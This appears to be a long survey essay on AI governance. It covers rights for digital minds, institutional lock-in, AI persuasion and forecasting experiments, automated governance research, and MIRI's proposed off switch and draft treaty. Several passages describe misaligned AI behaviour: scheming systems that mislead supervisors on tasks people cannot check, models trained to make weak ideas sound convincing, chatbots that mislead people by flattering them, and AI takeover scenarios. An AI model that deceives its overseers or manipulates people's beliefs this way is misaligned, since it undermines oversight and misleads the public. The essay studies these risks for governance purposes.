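If wrongly denying an AI a protection is 99 times as bad as wrongly granting it, a 1% chance that the AI can suffer is enough to justify the protection, whereas the chance must be above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, which does very little harm if the models feel nothing. Political rights have a much higher threshold, and this calculation understates their danger because an AI that can suffer might still use them to take control.

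Votes raise a further problem, because digital beings can copy themselves. Under a rule of one vote for each running copy, an AI that doubled its numbers every month would have more than 130 million votes after 27 months. Whoever could afford the most chips would win elections. Copying would also work for claiming extra shares of the universe, as a reader of the post on permanent inequality pointed out. The author suggested treating all copies of a person as one person. That works well at first, but copies have different experiences and may disagree strongly after ten years. If the law then counts them as separate people, copying still brings extra votes and shares after a delay, and if it never does, millions of distinct individuals might share a single vote. Reserving a fixed share of votes for all digital beings would protect humans from being outvoted, but somebody would have to decide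 how large that share should be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse leave this open, but they see the strongest case for rights that require others not to interfere, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI with these rights would have peaceful ways to get what it wants and less reason to deceive people. But property rights could raise the same problem as voting rights, since an AI that copies itself could work more cheaply than any human and gradually buy up the economy.

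They also suggest minimum standards of design. Any digital mind that could feel would have to be able to express its interests honestly, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wanted to leave its situation. Developers would not be allowed to restart a saved copy that had objected to being restarted. The rules should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, which is unlikely. The details are hard to specify. AI 2040 includes a ban on torture, but according to its space plan, defining torture precisely may take considerable thought by superintelligent AI.

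In a rapid intelligence explosion, a company could create millions of digital workers before a legislature had held its first hearing on their rights, and the company would then have a financial interest in what the legislature decided. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is to research which rights would be desirable and under what conditions.

### Lock-in

A bad decision about space or digital minds would matter more if later generations could not reverse it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They say much less about how likely this is.

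The first step is to preserve the goal. A government could store an entire AI mind and ask it to judge new cases, whereas a written constitution is short and later readers argue about its meaning. Digital error correction could keep the stored mind accurate for millions of years, and keeping copies in many places would protect against local accidents.

Next, the institution must keep acting on the goal. AI workers' values might change as they learn, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting them, or consulting a fresh copy of the original on important questions. Many copies could also vote. If each of 11 copies had a 10% chance of having drifted, and the drifts were independent, the chance that a majority had drifted would be only about three in 10,000. Voting would not help if the same flaw made all the copies drift.

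Finally, the institution must survive. If it began with overwhelming economic and military power, it could spread its equipment across the planet, keep energy sources that don't depend on sunlight, and watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a serious challenge. Finnveden and colleagues see alien civilisations as the main threat to it, apart from usable resources eventually running out.

They consider the first and last steps solid and are less sure about preventing drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve it by halting almost all change. They think a society could probably last a trillion years if it never met aliens.

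History gives reasons to doubt that lock-in is possible. The Nazi "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and Egyptians restored their old gods after the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to abolish them. Finnveden and colleagues reply that regimes have fallen because of foreign enemies, leaders' deaths, new technology and rebellion, and that AI could remove all four causes. Removing only one may achieve little, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they mention, found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. Lock-in therefore seems to require something close to a world government, or an agreement among great powers.

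Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important ever. The economist Robin Hanson had criticised that part and later replied to MacAskill about it. People may also not want a permanent order, or may fail to agree on one. Finnveden and colleagues answer that even a small yearly chance adds up. With a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state, the total chance is 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, though they point out that a society which made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have made something important permanent.

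The speed of an intelligence explosion adds a motive for lock-in. AI systems that think much faster than humans could bring centuries of political upheaval within one human lifetime, so people who only wanted to stay safe until old age might build very stable institutions. Those institutions would not have to be permanent at first. If one lasted 50 years, that could be enough time to work out how to make it last 500.

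Readers of AI 2040 disagreed about whether lock-in needs a central power. One expected religious settlers on other worlds to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. Another asked what would stop a believer from telling an obedient AI to keep them faithful forever. Others might then do the same to prove their loyalty, and the practice could spread without anyone planning it. The first reader still expected few people to choose this and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

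Forethought's *Better Futures*, an essay series from 2025, argues that lasting dependence on early choices is likely to arise soon. Forethought therefore wants any new global institutions to be explicitly temporary. An expiry date has little downside, but it only helps if someone can still enforce it. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of research on lock-in, recommends checking AI for secret loyalties, protecting training data and regulating surveillance. Some kinds of lock-in are still worth allowing, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep worse values from taking over. They suggest institutions that resist all change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting.

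### Whether it is too early to study these questions

Aligned superintelligence could probably design a fairer auction of galaxies than anyone can today, and might also understand consciousness better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this, and they want an agreement against sending probes to other stars partly to give people time to get such help. The useful work now is therefore on decisions that cannot wait, not on detailed plans for dividing galaxies. It includes work on defences that take years to build, legal defaults for AI systems that may be conscious, and expiry dates in treaties that diplomats will sign before an intelligence explosion begins. It also includes rules for asteroid mining if governments really are about to negotiate them.

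The AI 2040 supplement offers one argument for publishing such plans anyway. It warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks. A credible promise of fair shares could reduce that competition now, even if the details changed later. The post on permanent inequality accepts this reasoning but argues that tradable claims intensify the competition, because they reward whoever is richest when AGI arrives.

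Publishing also carries a political risk. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project left discussion of the galaxies out of its main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the topic too strange. Researchers who want those policymakers to act on weapons or digital minds within a few years have the same reason to keep the more distant questions separate.

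## AI tools for collective decisions and for governance research

To write laws on digital minds or treaties on new weapons, people must judge arguments about things that have never happened. AI could make this harder just when institutions have to decide quickly, a danger MacAskill and Moorhouse call epistemic disruption. It could come well before superintelligence, because existing chatbots already change people's minds.

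### How AI could damage public reasoning

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how well chatbots can mislead people. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results. About 91% of the theories were false, so the chatbot was usually right when it argued against them, but this gave it no clear advantage on average.

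In both experiments, people also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, although more of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed more collaborative because it agreed with suspicions people already had. A company competing for users would have a reason to sell AI advisers that flatter people in the same way.

The number of claims is also a problem. The chatbots made about 35 per conversation, and checking them all at five minutes each would take almost three hours. An official in a crisis may receive many such briefings a day. Even checking every claim may not be enough. In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. The chatbot could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

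More encouragingly, people who talked to a second chatbot that corrected the first one's false claims ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking also had a much larger effect than promotion on what people said they would post online. When the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence, three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, though most had not done so.

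### The case for bringing useful tools forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that people worried about AI should speed up the development of applications that would help society cope with it. Some of these would help people understand their situation, for example by forecasting new technologies, checking facts or advising leaders in a fast-moving crisis. Others would help rivals reach and verify agreements. A third group would tackle specific risks, for instance by automating alignment research or detecting a new virus early.

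Such a tool might help governments negotiate. Suppose one government will accept a pause in AI development only if it lasts at least six months, another will accept at most nine, and neither wants to reveal its limit. An AI system that both trusted could read their confidential instructions and propose seven months. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes secure AI intermediaries of this kind, which could also help with monitoring. For example, an AI arms inspector could report whether a country had broken a treaty without revealing its military secrets.

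The same tools could help a small group conspire. They could also make threats more credible, since a party that can bind itself to an agreement can also bind itself to carrying out a threat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge both dangers. Tools that let outsiders inspect an agreement are therefore safer than tools that only help the parties make one.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect to bring any important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable products soon after they become possible, but they think a few months could matter. If a model that can design a pandemic virus arrives in January and a good screening system arrives in March, the world is exposed for two months. Bringing the screening system forward by three months removes that gap. Delay also matters more when AI improves quickly, because a tool built on a three-month-old model is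 then much further behind the best available.

They suggest several ways to gain those months. Researchers can collect specialised training data and write tests of whether a tool works. Engineers can build software around existing models to improve their performance on a particular task. Advocates can persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for useful applications, or can prepare institutions to adopt them. One organisation can often do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application usually requires many parties to agree.

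This programme could also speed up AI progress in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that some applications, such as automated negotiation, are peripheral to core AI progress. This argument is weaker for tools that automate research, because a system that can do alignment research may also be able to make AI more capable.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools immediately, and thought the share could later exceed half. Forethought has since developed the proposals in more detail. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) covers tools for public knowledge, personal decisions, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance. The Future of Life Foundation has paid people to build prototypes. According to an AI-written summary on the Longterm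 Wiki, 30 fellows spent 12 weeks in 2025 on more than 25 projects, including fact-checking and mediation tools.

### Experiments with facts and group discussion

The best evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs comes from the same type of experiment that showed how it can mislead them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to study why talking to AI changes such people's minds. In the second of two experiments, a conversation about the theory lowered belief from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4 points. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 23% finished below it after discussing the theory, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group.

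In the first experiment, the researchers removed possible causes one at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

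Only removing facts and reasoning made a clear difference. The experiment could have missed smaller effects, since each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points. Still, the result suggests that the AI is effective mainly because it can supply the relevant evidence, and Costello and colleagues think people might do as well if they had the same evidence. This is promising for disputes in which the facts are known, but many questions about an intelligence explosion have no settled facts for a chatbot to supply.

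For disagreements about values, the best-known tool is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and rank new statements. Participants endorsed its statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups finished less divided than they began.

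The rule for counting votes matters as much as the quality of the drafts, and choosing one for a system used by a parliament would be a constitutional decision. Suppose four of five members give statement A nine points out of ten, the fifth gives it one, and all five give statement B six. A has the higher average, 7.4 to 6, and four of the five rank it first, but B wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied member. DeepMind's researchers tried both kinds of scoring in an earlier system. They later switched to rankings, partly because people can manipulate a points system by exaggerating how strongly they feel. In the 2024 tests, the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

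AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, which would save time but give people less practice in weighing arguments.

Another approach uses AI to prepare people for a discussion but not to take part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three to one of three preparations before a debate on a public policy. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality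 than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If scores follow a bell curve, an average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit was largest when members disagreed.

The scores measured how people argued, including how well they justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments, but not whether the groups reached better conclusions. The same AI model served as the chatbot and the judge, although Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and with human ratings of 108 messages.

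### AI against human forecasters

Forecasts are easier to judge because their outcomes eventually become known. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best AI systems still scored 0.017 points worse than superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accuracy), a gap equal to about a year of AI progress.

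In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on that benchmark. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

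Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the forecasters had worked mostly alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

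The suspicion that AI forecasters copy the market prices they are given has some support. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that had clearly beaten the market price it received. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten the market price either, so results on the market questions cannot show that either group added much of its own.

The complaint about old human forecasts is now much weaker. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems and current professionals, and Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead there. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals were 20 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, when it was statistically indistinguishable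 from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest on 20 August. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best humans.

AI now forecasts about as well as professionals on short-term questions, and much more cheaply. Governance research often needs forecasts that compare the outcomes of different choices. A government may want to know how likely a war is if it signs a treaty and how likely it is if it doesn't, but it will see the outcome of only one choice. There may also be no market price to consult. A good record on short-term questions is some reason to trust an AI system on these harder ones, but nobody can score its answers before the decision.

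### Delegating governance research

The researchers who design treaties and safety rules could use AI labour too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise starting with tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current systems. Some parts of governance research fit that description much better than others:

| Task | How people can check AI's work | What they may still miss |
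|---|---|---|
| Searching for laws, treaties and studies | Open the sources, and see whether the search finds documents they already know | Important documents that nobody knew about |
| Drafting a briefing or a bill | Compare each claim or clause with the evidence and instructions | Misleading emphasis |
| Modelling a policy's effects | Rerun the code, change the assumptions and try cases with known answers | A model that runs correctly but leaves out something essential |
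| Red-teaming, or searching a policy for weaknesses | Ask a lawyer or engineer to confirm each weakness | Weaknesses that the AI did not find |
| Devising an original strategy | Debate it, test its parts and wait for results | A persuasive mistake |

Checks on an AI system are stronger when the people running them already know the answers. For example, a team can hide ten loopholes in a draft treaty and ask the system to find them. If it finds nine, the team can roughly estimate how often the system misses loopholes of that kind, but not how often it misses kinds the team never thought of.

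Checking a model means testing its assumptions as well as its arithmetic. Recalculating MacAskill and Moorhouse's projections would catch the tenfold discrepancy between the table and the text, but it would not show whether thinking can replace laboratory equipment, which matters far more to their conclusion. An AI system could run the model under hundreds of assumptions and show which ones change the answer, but researchers would still have to decide which assumptions are plausible.

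Cheap AI labour also makes new methods possible. If a treaty has 12 disputed clauses and three possible versions of each, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible texts, too many for negotiators to read. AI could estimate how each government would react to each text and return a shortlist. Governments could then check the shortlist against their own preferences, which is much easier than finding suitable texts themselves.

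If AI takes over these tasks, human judgment becomes the scarce input. David Demitri Africa argues this about alignment research, where AI can suggest ways to turn a vague concern into mathematics but cannot yet judge whether the mathematics captures the concern. Africa doubts that this will change within 18 months, and recommends that funders stop paying people to do routine work and invest in senior researchers who choose good directions. That could later leave too few people with such judgment, because people usually learn it by doing junior work.

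### Why original strategy is hard to verify

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* why some research is harder to hand over to AI. In much research on making AI more capable, researchers can check whether a number improved. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which experiments can test a claim. Conceptual research often has neither a reliable number nor a decisive experiment, so people must judge whether the argument is good. Carlsmith places much alignment research in the experimental group, but some of it is conceptual. Most original work on governance strategy is also conceptual.

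Carlsmith takes some comfort that evaluation problems also slow the automation of other valuable work, including capabilities research, which gives companies strong reasons to solve them. But a solution may come too late in an intelligence explosion, and mistakes in other fields may matter less. An online commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that companies can judge capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure. A failure of alignment could be permanent, and so could the results of a strategy that lets one government gain lasting control.

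*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading" safety assessments even if no AI system deliberately sabotages it. This is because the research includes many tasks without clear criteria for success, and people supervise AI poorly on such tasks.

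Training AI on reviewers' approval could lower the quality of the governance research they accept. Suppose AI writes 1,000 strategy papers, of which 100 contain an important and correct idea. Reviewers accept 80% of those and 20% of the other 900, which gives 80 good papers and 180 bad ones, so 31% of the accepted papers are good. Now suppose developers train the system on reviewers' approval, and it learns to make weak ideas sound better. If reviewers then accept 60% of the bad papers, they approve 540 of them along with the same 80 good ones. The good share falls to 13%, and more AI labour would produce more papers without raising that share.

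Using other AI systems as reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. As with the copies in Finnveden and colleagues' voting scheme, adding more votes won't correct a flaw that all the reviewers share. Carlsmith also worries about scheming, in which an AI system deliberately deceives the people supervising it. Such a system could do excellent work on every task people can check and mislead them on the rest.

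Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* acknowledges that it has no clear solution. It expresses hope that researchers can find training methods that reward true conclusions over convincing ones, and suggests collecting records of how good researchers work, including their internal discussions. It also proposes training models only on text from before a certain date, so that people can test forecasting methods on later events unknown to the models. Researchers could similarly ask such a model to advise on an old arms-control dispute. This test would reveal poor judgment about familiar kinds of problems, but a good result would be weaker evidence of good judgment about problems that only an intelligence explosion could create.

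For now, the safest approach is to let AI propose strategies and to act mainly on the parts that people can check. A plan for an AI treaty may work only if satellites can find large data centres, a court has jurisdiction and rivals prefer the treaty to a race. Engineers can test the first condition and lawyers can examine the second. The third is a political judgment, and the people making it should not treat a well-written AI report as having settled it.

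### Who owns the advisers and who listens to them

Bias in AI advisers would be hard to notice. When a reader raised this problem, Forethought replied that people would partly find out as they went along, and could then correct the models or their instructions. Forethought also wants tests of whether a model has good habits of reasoning. Learning from mistakes works well for everyday advice, because users see many results and can change course, but it works badly for a decision about war or the control of superintelligence, which a government may make only once. For such decisions, officials should at least compare advisers from different developers and ask each to find errors in the others' work.

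Ownership of the tools is a more immediate problem. Forethought expects that whoever has the most computing power will be able to build the best tools, and this is often the companies that governments are trying to regulate. An official might have to ask a company's model whether to restrict that company. The research also depends on such companies, since Google DeepMind staff ran the experiments on the Habermas Machine and on AI-guided reflection. That is a good reason for independent groups to repeat the experiments, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

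As a compromise, Forethought proposes letting rich companies build the tools while independent organisations with less money test them in public. It also wants open records that let outsiders trace how a tool reached its answer. Public testing is much cheaper than training a leading model, and it would expose bias on questions with known answers. But testing cannot stop a company from withdrawing a tool or charging more than a regulator can pay, so governments also need several suppliers and some capacity of their own.

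Waiting for a perfect tool is also risky. People may come to trust a mediocre or slanted AI adviser simply because it was first, and it can then recommend itself over better ones. Forethought therefore favours early use of good tools, even though that also risks fixing people's trust too soon. It argues that some product will gain the advantage of being first anyway, so careful developers should not leave that position to others.

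Good advice achieves nothing if officials ignore it. Suppose a tool raises the chance of a correct recommendation from 60% to 80%, but officials follow recommendations only a quarter of the time and otherwise decide as they did before. The share of correct decisions then rises by only five percentage points. Doubling the share of advice they follow would do as much good as doubling the tool's improvement in accuracy. Forethought suggests introducing early versions so that officials become familiar with them, and a public record of accurate forecasts should also help. But officials may understand the advice and still reject it because it threatens their interests. Legislators and the public can put pressure on officials if they have access to the tools too, which is another reason not to reserve the best tools for the executive.

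The objection that companies will build these tools anyway is strongest for forecasting. Cassi AI, xAI, Google DeepMind and others already compete on ForecastBench, and Forethought agrees that forecasting probably attracts enough investment. A charity would add little by building another forecasting bot. It could do more by supplying data and independent tests, or by working on tools with few paying customers, such as systems for checking whether governments are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Companies have little reason to develop such systems before an agreement exists, and governments may refuse to sign one until they can verify compliance.

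## MIRI's agenda for an international off switch and halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley founded in 2000, wants governments to start now on preparing an agreement to limit AI. MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment until 2023, when it began to concentrate on policy and public communication. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the research agenda of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It lists about 400 questions and gives most weight to how governments could stop AI development if they decided to.

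### An agenda that expects alignment to come too late

Barnett and Scher expect AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive within years or decades, possibly before 2030. They think AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years, and perhaps much faster if AI automates AI research. Learning to align such systems may take decades. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on an explosion that lasts only months, because even an eight-year takeoff would be far too fast if alignment takes 30 years.

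MIRI wants to avoid four outcomes. The first is loss of control, meaning an AI takeover, which MIRI considers the default result of building superintelligence soon and thinks would probably kill everyone. The second is misuse, in which malicious or careless people cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons. The third is war between great powers over AI, and the fourth is authoritarian lock-in, such as a stable world dictatorship.

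Forethought asks who will control superintelligence if people align it. Barnett and Scher assume that nobody will align it in time, so they think it matters little whether the United States or China builds it first. Many of Forethought's questions are less urgent under that assumption. MIRI's agenda hardly covers the rights of digital minds or the division of space, and Barnett and Scher leave most decisions about what to do during a long moratorium for later.

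MIRI's researchers ask where the world's AI chips are, how long a country would need to build a secret data centre, and whether an American president could legally stop AI development tomorrow. They also ask how to discourage work on more efficient algorithms and how to make existing models worse at helping to build new ones, which reverses the usual aims of AI research. One of Forethought's concerns still applies, because whoever controls the means of stopping AI could abuse them.

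### The four scenarios

An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development and use. It would make possible a halt, an internationally coordinated stop to frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher want a halt that could last decades, but their immediate request is only for the switch. They hope that people who disagree about alignment will still want governments to be able to shut down a rogue system or a terrorist's project. They compare this path with three others:

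| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the capacity to stop AI and probably use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
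| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states deter each other by threatening to wreck AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project would leave too little time for alignment and could provoke China into sabotage or war. If it succeeded, one government would have power over all the others. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure the project would have to avoid. Even if it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, it would have only a 21% chance of avoiding all seven. They study the scenario anyway because they think a government may well try it. They ask how officials could measure the American lead, and how the project's leaders would recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous.

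Under light-touch regulation, companies race each other, foreign governments steal their models, and openly released models help terrorists. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Their questions about this approach include what governments should be able to see inside AI companies and how to slow the race between them.

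Sabotage can keep AI at a safe level only if each country can detect a dangerous project and stop it before it finishes. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. Countries that no longer feared each other might still build misaligned systems for profit. The research questions mainly concern which threats would be credible and whether carrying them out would lead to war.

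Barnett and Scher ask what should trigger the off switch, how to balance false alarms against missed dangers, and which computers governments would need to monitor. They divide a halt into an emergency response, a pause of months or years, and a long moratorium. They think the hardest part is persuading the people in power to build the switch.

The comparison favors the halt over the alternatives because the halt's low ratings assume that countries have already put it in place, while the ratings for a national project include what could go wrong on the way. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" as a drawback. But if negotiations fail, the world stays in one of the scenarios they consider unacceptable, so the risk of pursuing a halt depends heavily on its chance of success.

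### The draft agreement

Barnett and Scher noted that plans for an off switch lacked a concrete goal. Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supplied one, a draft treaty with 15 articles. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had also proposed a worldwide moratorium.

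The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. Other countries would gain access to AI chips by joining, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out.

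The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could give models that predate the treaty no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

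These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a low maximum to leave a margin for error.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters, on the assumption that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips:

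| H100s in a hidden cluster | How easily governments could find it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | 4 months |

A cluster of a few hundred chips could therefore escape detection and break the main limit within months. With 2025 algorithms this would be tolerable, because the resulting model would be no more capable than those already in public use. The limit on further training is easier to break. Sixteen unmonitored chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained above 10^24 FLOP, many of them free to download.

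Inspectors would also check what the declared chips were doing, using cameras, power measurements and records of the work. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell which of these the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agenda warns that tracking will get harder if more suppliers appear.

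The plan works best if governments act before AI can automate AI research. After that, running existing models becomes dangerous too, and inspectors need to know what people are asking the models to do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research to make such checks necessary. Since then, AI has sped up engineers' work at Anthropic, though probably by less than they report, so monitoring that doesn't check what models are used for may no longer be enough.

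### Algorithmic progress and the ban on research

Limits on computing power fail if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in just over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^24, and anyone with 16 chips could complete the smaller run in a week without asking permission. If the yearly gain is tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the smaller run would match the larger one in two years.

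The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in former AI companies. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates free speech.

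Restricting research is the least secure part of the plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI undetected, whereas a large data centre uses enough power for intelligence agencies to notice. Nuclear secrecy also began when governments employed most of the experts, but much knowledge about AI is already public. If AI systems can do the research, tracking human researchers will reveal less.

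Even an imperfect ban could extend the four years to eleven if it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold. But progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary computing power about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could weaken the limits with little warning.

### Enforcement and the temptation to cheat

Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would let them sabotage computer systems, seize chips or destroy data centres, even in countries that had never signed. They could not use these measures as a pretext for conquest or regime change, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

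This last resort resembles the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which Barnett and Scher say carries a high risk of war. The treaty would add agreed limits, inspections and a procedure for disputes, so an attack should be rarer and less surprising. That may be enough to restrain a small country, but China or the United States seems very unlikely to accept a strike on its own data centres because it had signed a treaty that allowed it.

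Either of the two leading powers could also block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because inspectors could visit only if both agreed. The other would then have to rely on its spies, satellites and whistleblowers.

Whether a government would cheat on the treaty depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it values sole control of aligned superintelligence at 1, life under the treaty at 0.7 and catastrophe at 0. If it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, an undetectable project is worth 0.9, and it will cheat. If there is a 50% chance that others will stop the project and impose penalties, leaving the government with an outcome it values at 0.4, cheating is worth 0.65, and it will comply.

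Scher and colleagues reply that everyone loses a race to superintelligence. In this example, a government that put the chance of catastrophe above 30% would comply even without monitoring. The treaty therefore needs either widely shared fear of catastrophe or good detection of violations. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will become harder, and perhaps impossible, as AI advances.

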